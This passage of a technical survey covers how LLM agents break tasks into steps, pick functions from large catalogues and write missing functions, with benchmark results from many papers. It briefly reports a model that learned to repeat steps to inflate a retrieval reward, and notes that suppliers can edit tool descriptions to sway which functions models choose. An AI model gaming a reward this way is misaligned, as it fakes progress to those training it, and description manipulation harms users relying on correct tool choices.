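| TaskBench, multimedia tools | GPT-4 | 90.9 | 69.3 |
| TaskBench, everyday services | GPT-4 | 96.9 | 80.5 |
| WorFBench | GPT-4 | 67.3 | 52.5 |
| WorFBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.7 | 52.5 |
| WorFBench | o1-preview | 66.7 | 51.6 |

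Every model in WorFBench scored between 14 and 20 points lower on graphs than on sequences. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because one wrong arrow can remove a step from the match. When Qiao and colleagues supplied the correct steps and asked only for the arrows, the models improved but still did poorly. The reasoning model o1-preview did no better overall than GPT-4.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the reference plans also have weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote most of the reference plans in WorFBench from correct function calls, and people then checked the test set. When GPT-4 had to plan without seeing those calls, its plans matched the references only moderately well. Some of the difference may come from plans that would have worked but divided the task differently.

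### Training a model to decompose

Qiao and colleagues also trained two small models on their reference plans. Qwen-2-7B's graph score rose from 43.7 to 70.4 on the kinds of task it had trained on. The training helped less on database tasks, which were absent from the training data. Its score there rose from 39.7 to 48.7, still below GPT-4's 54.4.

*D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a weakness in the Qwen3 models, which reason in writing before they act. This reasoning helped with single requests for function calls, but in conversations with several turns the models did worse than specialised models that don't reason first. To find out why, the researchers sampled 20 responses per request from Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They sorted the passages of reasoning into four types: dividing the task, reconsidering an earlier thought, checking a result and drawing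 a conclusion from an assumption. In multi-turn tasks, the model seldom divided the task and very often reconsidered earlier thoughts.

Xu and colleagues call this "Lazy Reasoning", a slightly misleading name for reasoning that is long but unproductive. They count a response as lazy if it contains more than 300 tokens of reasoning and more than three reconsiderations. On mathematics problems, some extra reasoning was associated with more correct answers. On multi-turn function calling, right and wrong answers were almost the same length and contained almost the same number of reconsiderations.

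In one example, a user wants to set a travel budget of 50,000 yuan, but the budget function accepts only dollars. Qwen3-8B reasons at length that it must convert the amount first, but then issues both calls together, with the placeholder "exchanged_value" where the dollar amount should be. The model trained with D-CORE converts the money, waits for the result of 7,142.86 dollars, and then sets the budget.

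To test their explanation, the researchers prompted Qwen3-8B to divide each request into subtasks, then gave it the subtasks one by one in place of the original request. Accuracy improved substantially. In one case, the model used 799 reasoning tokens instead of 1,616 and answered correctly. This supports the idea that the model could carry out the steps but did not divide the task unprompted.

The training method has two stages. The first, self-distillation, turns the model's own guided work into training examples:

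1. Give the model a request together with the correct function calls, called the reference trajectory, and a few examples. Ask it to work backwards to a list of subtasks.
2. Have the same model reason through each subtask and make the call. If the subtasks depend on each other, run each call and pass on its result before starting the next.
3. Join the subtasks, reasoning, calls and results into one continuous response, and keep it only if the calls agree with the reference.
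4. Train the model to produce that response from the original request alone, without the reference.

The researchers made 40,000 examples this way. The trained model divided tasks much more often but reconsidered less, and its answers to any one request became very similar. That caused a problem for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The usual method here, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same request and compares each score R with the group's average:

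A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every answer in the group scores 3, the average is also 3, so A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from that request.

D-CORE replaces a zero with a small bonus, min(αH, δ). Here H is the entropy of the model's choice of the next token, a measure of how uncertain it was:

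H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible tokens and p is the probability of each. If the model was certain, H is zero and there is no bonus. If it was evenly split between two words, H is about 0.69, which gives a bonus of 0.069 at the chosen setting of α = 0.1. The limit δ = 0.5 keeps the bonus from growing too large. Uncertain choices often involve words such as "but" and "perhaps", so the bonus brings back some of the reconsidering that self-distillation had removed.

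Xu and colleagues tested the result on version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCLv3) and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

| | Qwen3-8B | After D-CORE | Qwen3-14B | After D-CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, average | 66.3% | 77.7% | 65.9% | 79.3% |
| BFCLv3, multi-turn | 33.0% | 63.8% | 36.6% | 67.4% |
| τ-bench | 29.0% | 47.6% | 33.6% | 51.3% |

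Errors accompanied by Lazy Reasoning fell from 45% to 6% on the multi-turn tasks. The 8B model also improved on a newer version of τ-bench, though by less, from 33.0% to 39.6%.

Separate tests of the two stages show that the multi-turn gains depended on self-distillation. GRPO applied directly to Qwen3-8B lowered its multi-turn score to 26.8%. Self-distillation alone raised it to 57.5%, and ordinary GRPO afterwards raised it to 67.4%. Using GRPO with the entropy bonus at the chosen setting instead gave 63.8%, which is 3.6 points lower. The researchers chose that setting as the best balance between trying new lines of reasoning and relying on ones that already worked. It also had the highest average across both benchmarks, 57.6% compared with 55.6% for ordinary GRPO.

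A case from τ-bench suggests that the bonus helps the model learn what to keep together in one subtask. A customer wanted to return a garden hose and a backpack from the same order, and the function required both items in one call. After ordinary GRPO, the model created one subtask per item and returned only the hose. With the bonus, it created one subtask per order and included both items. When the bonus was ten times higher, it tried to put three different orders into one subtask and failed again.

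D-CORE needs no stronger model as a teacher, since the model writes its own training examples, but it does need the reference trajectories. Qwen3-8B decomposed 73.8% of requests successfully without references or examples, compared with 93.2% when it had both. Training on the unguided decompositions lowered its τ-bench score from 29.0% to 20.3%. Xu and colleagues also tried references from a stronger model, Qwen3-Max. Decomposition succeeded almost as often, at 92.8%, but the τ-bench score was only 29.6%. Correct references seem to matter a great deal, so a developer whose requests have no known solutions may gain little from the method.

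The models are also small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether much larger models have the same weakness or would benefit from the same training.

### How well current models decompose

The most direct evidence about a recent frontier model comes from everyday instructions instead of function calls. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the goals of 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, such as making cake flour from ordinary flour. A judge model then checked each plan for mistakes serious enough to prevent success, but accepted different wording and harmless extra steps. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid plan for 92.1% of the goals. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters 82.5% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain.

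The same model did much worse when it received all the correct steps in random order. It restored the original order for 63.0% of procedures, and for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The test accepts only one order, so these scores may not reflect the old gap between listing steps and ordering them. The six steps for the card question have four valid orders, because the first two can change places and so can the two sums. An exact comparison would mark three of the four wrong. On a measure that gives credit for nearly correct orders, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.6 out of 100 even on the longest procedures.

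GPT-5.6 Sol also had trouble finding mistakes. When Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of a procedure with a step from another procedure on a similar subject, the model identified the wrong step only 66.5% of the time. An agent needs this ability to revise its own plans, so a model that writes good plans may still revise them badly. Across all the models and settings tested, the share of valid plans was an average of 16.2 percentage points lower on procedures published in 2026 than on older ones. Familiarity with the older pages may explain part of that drop, but the two sets of procedures also differ in other ways.

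Results closer to the card question come from older models. Nathan and colleagues had 14 models plan answers to questions about call-centre data. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on their strictest comparison, with 49.75% of its plans rated very close to the reference. Models had particular trouble with questions that asked several things at once and with plans of more than four steps. Yet the four models with the best overall scores all received more than 9.3 out of 10 for dependencies. They lost more points for giving a function an unsuitable instruction and for consulting only one source when the question needed two. The scores are not directly comparable with WorFBench, because a model did the grading and the plans listed the dependencies beside each step, which may be easier than drawing a separate graph. Still, they suggest that recording dependencies is not necessarily the hardest part of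 planning.

The *DisasterBench* results include newer models, but they measure decomposition together with choosing functions and filling in their inputs. Accuracy fell sharply for plans of more than two steps. Chen and colleagues located the first mistake in each failed plan and found that it was most often a wrong function or a wrong input, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model divided the task badly.

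Benchmarks that score only the final outcome reveal even less. An agent that answers A to the card question may have left the handbook out of its plan, or it may have planned to read the handbook and then counted payments anyway. Even the right answer can come from a faulty method. D-CORE's main results have the same limitation, because BFCLv3 and τ-bench measure whether the model completed the task, not how it divided the task into steps. Telling these cases apart requires either a record of the plan and a reference that allows for valid alternatives, or an experiment that changes only the planner.

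## Choosing an existing function for a step

Once an agent has a step to carry out, it needs a function that does the job. If the catalogue holds only a handful of functions, the model can read every schema and choose. Larger catalogues usually call for four stages:

1. A search narrows the catalogue to a shortlist.
2. The application shows the model the schemas on the shortlist.
3. The model picks one function, or declines if none fits.
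4. The model fills in the arguments.

Giving the model only a shortlist of functions saves a great deal of context. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical function description at about 200 tokens, so a hundred descriptions take up 20,000 tokens before the model has read the request. The paper recommends checking separately whether the shortlist contained the right function, whether the model chose it and whether the call worked. Otherwise a developer can't tell which stage to repair.

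### An error that raises no warning

Suppose the payments company's catalogue contains two similar functions. `fraud_rate_by_count` divides the number of fraudulent payments by the number of all payments, and `fraud_rate_by_value` divides the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments. Both take a scheme and a year and return a percentage. Either one would replace the filtering, adding and dividing in the six-step plan.

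| Function called | Scheme A | Scheme B | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fraud_rate_by_count` | 2% | 1% | A |
| `fraud_rate_by_value` | 1% | 4% | B |

The application accepts both calls, because both functions exist and the arguments have the right types. Neither call returns an error, and a fraud rate of 2% is as believable as 1%. An agent that picks the first function can give the wrong answer even with a sound plan and correct arithmetic.

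The wording of the step strongly affects which function the agent chooses. "Find each scheme's fraud rate" matches both functions equally well, while "Find the fraudulent share of each scheme's payment value" matches only one, but the agent can write the more specific step only after reading the handbook. The function names in this example also show the difference, but a real catalogue might call them `get_fraud_rate` and `fraud_stats` and explain it only in a description, or not at all.

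### Making the shortlist

A common method uses embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for MCP functions. In advance, a program fetches the list of functions from each server, writes a short text about each function from its name, purpose and parameters, and stores the embedding of that text. When a request arrives, the program computes the request's embedding and returns the functions whose embeddings are closest.

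They tested this on 140 requests and 121 functions from five servers.

| Functions on the shortlist | Requests with at least one relevant function listed | Share of all relevant functions listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 90.6% |

The middle column looks much better because many requests had several relevant functions and finding one counted as a success. But an agent that has to read a file and then post it to a chat channel needs both functions. The search did worst on file operations, where a list of three contained only 49.3% of the relevant functions, probably because the descriptions of reading, writing and copying a file are similar.

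Mudunuri and colleagues also report that their shortlists, whatever their length, cut the tokens used for descriptions by 99.6%. That figure can't be right for the longest shortlists, which include ten of the 121 descriptions. Ten descriptions of average length make up about 8% of the total, so the reduction is roughly 92%, which is still large.

Older search methods such as BM25 rank texts by the words they share with the request, so they work badly when a function's description uses different words. In one collection that Repantis and colleagues tested, BM25 put the right function first for 33% of requests, compared with 60% for an embedding model.

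An embedding model processes the request and each function's description separately, so it can miss a small difference such as "count" versus "value". *MagicSelector* (2026), from the search team at the phone maker Honor, adds a reranker, a second model that reads the request together with each candidate's description and scores the match. Scoring the whole catalogue this way would take too long, so the reranker scores only the candidates that the embedding search returns.

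To teach the reranker fine distinctions, the team has the current version rank the candidates, then uses the highest-scoring wrong functions as negative examples in the next round of training. For a step about the share of payment value, `fraud_rate_by_count` would be a useful negative example, while a function that sends emails would be too easy to reject.

### Letting the model search

The application can also offer the search as a function. The model then writes a query, reads the results and searches again if it needs to. For the card question, it might search for "fraud rate", find the two competing functions, and then search for one that looks up the company's definition.

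*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 765 requests and a catalogue of about 16,000 web functions. The average request needed 2.35 calls. The functions each model chose were compared with a reference set using F1, the combination of precision and recall that TaskBench applies to plans. GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 and chose exactly the reference set for 33.6% of requests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.560 and matched the set exactly for 36.9%. Some of the other choices may also have worked, because the catalogue has so many similar functions.

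Dai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models to search. For the first 30% of training, each search covered only one category, such as finance, so that the results resembled each other and the models had to learn to tell them apart. After that, each search covered the whole catalogue.

Like GRPO, ToolSearcher compares each attempt with the group's average, but it rewards individual searches as well as the final choice. Suppose finding `fraud_rate_by_value` counts as 1 and missing it as 0. If only one of five attempts finds it, that search gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2. If four find it, each successful search gets (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5, so the model learns most from searches it does not yet do reliably. The final choice can be rewarded only if the searches found every function the request needs, which discourages the model from guessing names it has not seen.

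Without rewards for individual searches, the larger of the two models made an average of two searches per request instead of four, and the share of needed functions it found fell from 68.0% to 45.6%.

The next table gives F1 scores for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with catalogues of three sizes.

| Functions in the catalogue | Untrained | Best other training method | ToolSearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
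| 4,000 | 0.573 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| 8,000 | 0.520 | 0.644 | 0.651 |
| 16,000 | 0.408 | 0.518 | 0.531 |

Training raised the score by 0.12 to 0.13 at every catalogue size, but all scores fell as the catalogue grew. ToolSearcher scored at most 0.013 higher than the best other method, so most of the gain seems to come from practising search with feedback, whatever the exact reward. With 16,000 functions, the trained model came close to GPT-5.5, but it had been trained on requests of the same kind.

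The training also helped with unfamiliar functions. AppWorld is a simulation of everyday apps with 457 functions, none of which ToolSearcher had trained on. GPT-5 mini completed 37.2% of the tasks when it wrote programs using the functions that the trained Qwen3-4B had selected, compared with 15.2% when it used the untrained model's selections.

### How long the shortlist should be

A shortlist that includes the whole catalogue always contains the right function, but it gives the model no help in choosing. A search can therefore have a high success rate simply because it returns long lists. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing each list with a random list of the same length. They call their measure bits over random:

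BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand).

P_obs is the share of requests for which the list contains at least one right function, and P_rand is the chance that a random list does. For a catalogue of N functions, of which R are right, and a list of K functions,

P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If only one function is right, this is simply K / N. Each additional bit means that the search beats chance by twice as much.

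Suppose the payments company has 20 functions and only `fraud_rate_by_value` is right.

| Functions on the shortlist | Search includes the right one | Random list includes it | Ratio | BoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 3 bits |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 2 | 1 bit |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 bits |

The list of ten always contains the right function, but it narrows the choice much less than the list of two. In a catalogue of 500 functions, a list that always contains the right one scores 7.4 bits if it has three functions and 2.3 bits if it has 100.

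The more functions that suit a step, the more likely a random list is to include one. If ten functions in a catalogue of 100 are suitable, a random list of 30 contains at least one of them about 98% of the time, so even a perfect search can hardly do better than chance. As a rule of thumb, this happens once K × R / N reaches 3 to 5, where K is the length of the list, R is the number of suitable functions and N is the size of the catalogue. The basic measure also counts a list as successful if it contains just one right function, which can be misleading when a step needs several. A stricter version requires a minimum number of right functions.

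A very short list can score well and still leave out the right function too often, so the score is not enough to decide how long a list should be. Repantis and colleagues used the score to train a small program that goes down a ranked list and decides after each function whether to stop. They then showed the program's lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 requests and 370 functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard.

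| Shortlist | Contains the right function | Claude picks it when it is there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Variable, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 functions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The percentages in that column cover different requests, so Claude's 93.1% doesn't show that the variable lists work better. The lists of five also included the right function for some harder requests where the variable lists left it out. Overall, the lists of five led to more right choices, but only by about two requests.

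The disadvantage of short lists was clearer for the 23 requests where the search ranked the right function second to fifth. Claude chose correctly for 60.9% of these when given five functions and for about 48% when given the variable lists. The problem remained when embeddings replaced BM25 and improved the search. Lists of five then contained the right function for 97.5% of requests, but the variable lists shrank to 1.4 functions on average and contained it for only 85.0%.

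Very long lists of search results lower performance. When Dai and colleagues increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20, the F1 of their trained Qwen3-4B rose slightly, from 0.531 to 0.540. At 40 results, it dropped to 0.412. They had trained the model with five results per search, but the untrained model's score also fell by about half between 20 and 40 results.

Honor's team sets the list's length by looking for a sudden drop in the reranker's scores. If the top four functions score 0.95, 0.93, 0.41 and 0.38, the largest drop comes after the second, so this cut keeps the first two. The program also looks for the point where neighbouring descriptions on the list suddenly stop resembling each other, and uses whichever cut keeps more functions. For the card question, this method would probably keep both fraud-rate functions and leave the choice to the model.

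### Searching by step instead of by request

The question "Which card scheme had the highest fraud rate in 2023?" resembles the descriptions of the two fraud-rate functions, but not the description of a function that searches the handbook, which the agent also needs. The step "Look up the handbook's definition of the fraud rate" does resemble that description. An application can therefore run one search per step, merge the results, remove duplicates and keep the highest-ranked functions.

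Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PCTD*, train a model to write steps that make this kind of search work well. For every training request, they search once with the original request and once with the model's steps, and they reward the improvement:

reward = λ₁ × max(0, N_steps − N_request) + λ₂ × (C_steps − C_request).

N is a ranking score called NDCG, which is 1 when the right functions are at the top of the list and falls as they move down. With one right function in position r, it equals 1 / log₂(r + 1). If using the steps moves the function from third place to first, N rises by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. If the function was already first with the original request, this term can't add to the reward. C is 1 if the list contains every function the request needs and 0 otherwise, so the model loses reward if its steps drop a function that was found with the original request. The constants λ₁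 and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

Earlier methods rewarded the ranking itself, which gave the model credit even when the original request would have worked just as well. Zhao and colleagues found that models also learned to repeat steps, because repetition could improve the match with a function's description. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

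When only the improvement was rewarded, 5.2% of the steps were still repetitions. Zhao and colleagues added a second reward from a model that judges the steps' completeness, accuracy and similar qualities against a human-written reference. Repetition fell to 0.7%, and the ranking score for functions absent from the training data rose from 78.6 to 82.7 out of 100.

The table shows this score on two collections, again for functions absent from the training data. The trained methods use Qwen3-8B.

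| Search based on | MTDTool (237 phone functions) | ToolRet (44,000 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 50.6 | 37.0 |
| Steps from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not trained for this | 73.3 | 32.9 |
| Steps from ToolQP, an earlier trained method | 77.9 | 37.8 |
| Steps from PCTD | 82.7 | 39.8 |

The gain on MTDTool was very large, but some of it may come from restating requests rather than dividing them into steps. MTDTool includes many conversations with several turns, and a message such as "and the same for tomorrow" is useless as a search query until a model restates it in full. On ToolRet, the gain was under three points, and searching with DeepSeek's steps gave worse results than searching with the original request.

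*MagicSelector* trains decomposition the same way but combines it with a search model trained on function descriptions. Its results suggest that much of the benefit of decomposition disappears once the search is good. On the ToolRet collection, an untrained embedding model scored 45.5, a trained one 54.2, and a trained one with the reranker 59.4. Adding decomposition raised the score from 59.4 to 59.9 on ToolRet and from 96.0 to 96.3 on MTDTool. On ToolBench, it lowered the score for the top result from 85.7 to 84.2. A developer who can train a search model on the company's own functions should probably do that first.

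### What sways the model's choice

The parameters in a schema mainly serve the last stage, in which the model fills in the arguments, but they also affect which function it chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined records of 367,174 MCP functions and found that functions that do the same thing vary greatly. For example, the 169 functions named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters.

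To measure the effect of such differences, they gave five models a request and two, three or five functions that could all carry it out. The functions differed in only one respect: the server's name, the function's name, the description or the parameters. There were five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, with 50 requests each. The models included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Li and colleagues rotated the order of the functions and estimated the effect of position separately:

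P(choose i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if function i has the more common name or parameters, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. The term γᵢ is the effect of the function's position in the list. A difference with coefficient β multiplies the function's odds of being chosen by e^β.

| What differed among three functions | Estimates clearly different from zero | Main pattern |
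|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 of 28 | Models usually preferred common names and separate fields |
| Description | 21 of 30 | All 21 favoured the description that explained the parameters |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | Smaller effects, sometimes in opposite directions |
| Function name | 6 of 29 | Rarely mattered |

Among the clear effects, the median size was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.4.

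Renaming one field could almost stop a model from choosing a function. In a choice between two email functions, renaming the field `to` as `recipient_id` in one of them reduced its share of choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it as `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier, which the model doesn't have, rather than an email address. When they gave the matching fields in both functions the same description, the preference largely disappeared.

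When functions are very similar, their order in the list can determine which one a model chooses. When two functions for placing an order differed only in the server's name or the function's name, all five models picked the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials. The two fraud-rate functions have identical parameters, so if the step doesn't specify which rate it needs, their order could determine whether the agent answers A or B.

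These effects matter more when suppliers compete. Independent developers write most MCP descriptions, and some benefit when a model calls their function instead of a rival's. The edits in this study did not change what the functions could do, so a supplier could attract more calls without improving its function. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which edited descriptions increased a function's use more than tenfold. Embedding search uses the same descriptions, so a supplier may also be able to influence which functions are shortlisted.

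A developer can reduce this influence by rewriting all the descriptions in one style and varying the order of the list. The result for `recipient_id` suggests that uniform descriptions help with misleading names. They may not help with every difference, because adding field descriptions had no consistent effect when one function grouped its parameters into a single object. The advantage of a fuller description can also shrink when competing functions have one too. For Gemini 3.5 Flash choosing among three email functions, the coefficient was 3.50 when one function had the fuller description and −1.83 when two did.

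### Declining when nothing fits

A search that always returns its best matches will return a function even when none in the catalogue is suitable. The cut-off in *MagicSelector*, for example, always keeps at least one function. Mudunuri and colleagues include an optional threshold that removes functions with low similarity, which can leave the list empty. A threshold would not help with the two fraud-rate functions, since both descriptions closely resemble the request. In such cases, the model has to detect that a listed function does the wrong thing.

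Repantis and colleagues required Claude to choose exactly one function from each list. With lists of five, the right function was missing for 15.8% of requests, so Claude could only choose wrongly. For another 10.9%, the list included the right function, but Claude picked another. Allowing Claude to decline could help with the first group, because the agent could then search again or write its own function. It would help less with the second, where Claude needed to distinguish between similar functions.

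Models have more trouble declining a function that does most of what the request asks. Li and colleagues asked five models to send an email with a copy to a second person, and offered two functions, only one of which had a `cc` field. All five chose that function in every valid trial. When the researchers renamed that function's `to` field to `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it only 53% to 67% of the time, and otherwise picked the function that could not send the copy. In a real application, the email would go out without an error, but the second person would never receive it.

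Models also sometimes call functions that do not exist. The application can catch this by checking the name against the catalogue. Dai and colleagues told their models to return only names that appeared in the search results. Neither measure prevents a model from choosing a real function that is wrong for the step.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, includes requests that none of the supplied functions can serve, and the correct response to these is to make no call. It often supplies only a few functions per request, so Repantis and colleagues had to pool 370 functions to study shortlists. A good score therefore shows that a model can choose well from a short list, but not that an agent can find the right function among thousands. The average score also hides large differences between kinds of task. In the D-CORE experiments, for example, Qwen3-8B scored much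 lower on conversations with several turns.

A developer can test whether an agent declines unsuitable functions by removing the right function from its catalogue and repeating the request. Without `fraud_rate_by_value`, a good agent would calculate the rate from the payment totals or report that it can't answer. An agent that calls `fraud_rate_by_count` instead and answers A fails the test.

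## Building a function when none fits

An agent that finds no suitable function in the catalogue can write one, if the developer allows it to run code. The work has five parts:

1. Notice that no existing function does what the step requires.
2. Specify the new function's inputs and output.
3. Write the code.
4. Test it on cases with known answers.
5. Use it once and discard it, or store it for later requests.

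### A fraud rate by value

Suppose the payments company's catalogue contains `fraud_rate_by_count` but no function that calculates the fraud rate by value. An agent notices the gap only if it compares the description of `fraud_rate_by_count` with the handbook's definition.

The new function should take a scheme and a year and return a percentage, as the existing one does. The specification also has to cover a scheme with no payments that year. Returning 0% would make the scheme look free of fraud, so it is better to return an error.

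```python
def fraud_rate_by_value(payments, scheme, year):
    """Percentage of a scheme's payment value in one year
    that was fraudulent."""
    rows = [p for p in payments
            if p["scheme"] == scheme and p["year"] == year]
    total = sum(p["eur"] for p in rows)
    if total == 0:
        raise ValueError("No payments for this scheme and year")
    fraud = sum(p["eur"] for p in rows if p["fraudulent"])
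    return 100 * fraud / total
```

The application supplies the payment records, so the model fills in only the scheme and the year.

A useful test needs data on which the likely mistakes give different answers. If every test payment were worth €10, a version that counted payments would return the same percentage as one that added up euros, and it would pass. These five payments avoid that problem:

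| Scheme | Year | Value | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | €60 | No |
| A | 2023 | €20 | No |
| A | 2023 | €20 | Yes |
| A | 2022 | €100 | Yes |
| B | 2023 | €100 | No |

For scheme A in 2023, the correct result is 20 / 100, or 20%. Each of the following mistakes gives a different number.

| Version of the function | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 20% |
| Counts payments instead of adding up euros | 33% |
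| Divides by the value of honest payments only | 25% |
| Ignores the year | 60% |
| Ignores the scheme | 10% |

The test's expected answer has to come from the handbook's definition. If the model mistakenly treats a fraud rate as a share of payments, it will write a test that expects 33%, and its wrong function will pass.

### How good the written functions are

Functions that change data need further checks. In *CrossEnv* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, a coding agent writes the missing functions and the system calls each one. A function that reads data must return the right information and leave the data unchanged. After a function creates, updates or deletes a record, the system runs a query to confirm the change. The system also tries invalid inputs and conflicting operations, and sends any failure back to the coding agent to fix.

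Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, measured how well models write functions from a plain description, without a schema. Their reference set was 86 existing MCP servers with 508 functions. Each model wrote its functions either in a single pass or in a loop of up to ten steps in which it could run and repair its code. They then ran tests that the models had not seen, and had the same model, Qwen3-14B, attempt tasks with each set of new functions.

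| Functions written by GPT-5.1 | Single pass | With running and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Server starts and responds | 0.759 | 0.941 |
| Match with the reference schemas (F1) | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Unit tests, relaxed criteria | 0.281 | 0.421 |
| Unit tests, strict criteria | 0.161 | 0.246 |
| Success on tasks | 0.372 | 0.604 |

Running the code helped at every level, but fewer than a quarter of the functions passed the strict tests, which include boundary cases and invalid inputs. Tasks can still succeed with functions that fail these tests, presumably because many tasks never reach a boundary case. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so current models probably do better.

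### Two systems from 2023

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LATM, a system in which a strong model writes functions for a cheaper one to use. LATM gives GPT-4 three solved examples of a task and asks for a general Python function. GPT-4 then turns three more examples into test calls. If they pass, the system packages the function with those calls as a guide for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

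With these functions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at scheduling meetings rose from 18.9% to 100%. On a logical deduction task it rose from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below the 88.8% that GPT-4 reached by writing out its reasoning.

The saving depends on reuse. Let C be the cost of a call to the strong model and c the cost of a call to the cheap one. If writing and testing a function takes k calls to the strong model, then n requests cost kC + nc instead of nC. The function pays for itself when

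n > kC / (C − c).

"Large Language Models as Tool Makers" has a stronger model write a function that a cheaper model then uses, and it puts the price of a call to the stronger model at more than 15 times that of a call to the cheaper one. If the ratio is exactly 15 and building the function takes ten calls to the stronger model, then building it costs less than sending every request to the stronger model once there are at least eleven requests.

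LATM also has a dispatcher, a cheap model that checks whether a stored function suits each new request. It correctly decided whether a new function was needed about 96% of the time. But the tasks were as different as sorting words and scheduling meetings, so this is weak evidence that it could tell two fraud rates apart. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the functions, it failed in all five attempts on three of the six tasks. On the hard tasks, it failed mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

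*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) separates the general method from the details of a problem. The model first writes a general function, such as a solver for three equations with three unknowns, and then writes code that calls it with the problem's own numbers. If the program returns an error, the model repairs it. On competition mathematics, ChatGPT solved 59.7% of problems this way and 57.2% when it wrote both parts together. It solved 53.9% when it wrote an ordinary program, with the same chance to repair it. The repair stage responds only to errors, so it would not catch a function that runs without error but gives the wrong answer.

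### Noticing that a function would help

LATM and CREATOR tell the model to write a function. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, tested whether models look for one unprompted when their resources are limited. They write the chance of success as

S = C × R × E + G.

C is the chance that the agent obtains the parts it needs, R is the chance that it then builds the tool, and E is the chance that it succeeds once it has built the tool. G is the chance that it succeeds without the tool.

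The first test is a game with nine to eleven locked doors. Examining a door yields a random key and a fragment. The agent can keep collecting keys, or it can combine the right two kinds of fragment into a machine that can produce any key. With ten doors, the agent has 47 actions, about 20% more than collecting keys takes on average. Larger models generally won more often, but they did not always build the machine more often. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

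A second test gave Qwen models a long division and between 4 and 20 unexplained functions, one of which would return the answer. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 found that function in 29% of cases, and the 27-billion-parameter version in only 2%. The larger model still succeeded far more often overall, 88% against 46%, because it could usually do the division itself. When the prompt said that exactly one function could solve the problem, the larger model found it 60% of the time. Its 2% rate was therefore at least partly due to not searching, which was a fairly sensible approach. Not searching made less sense for the largest model of the older Qwen3 family, which found the function in only 6% of cases and solved none of the divisions by hand. Because the test supplied finished functions and switched off written reasoning, it measures how readily models search for a function more than how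 well they build one.

### Which models benefit

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of functions for agents that operate websites. GPT-5 mini wrote one set and GPT-4o another, mostly by packaging sequences of clicks and typing. The third consisted of interfaces that human developers had written for the sites. Five models attempted the tasks in WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, with and without each set.

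| Model using the functions | Written by GPT-5 mini | Written by GPT-4o | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 31.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

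Functions written by GPT-5 mini helped the three models that did worse than GPT-5 mini without functions. On this benchmark and a second one, GPT-4o's functions consistently helped only GPT-5 nano, the one model clearly weaker than GPT-4o. Lou and colleagues also had GPT-5 write functions for one site in each of the two model-written frameworks. GPT-5 nano gained 7.7 and 12.3 points from these, while GPT-5 itself gained about one point, or one or two tasks.

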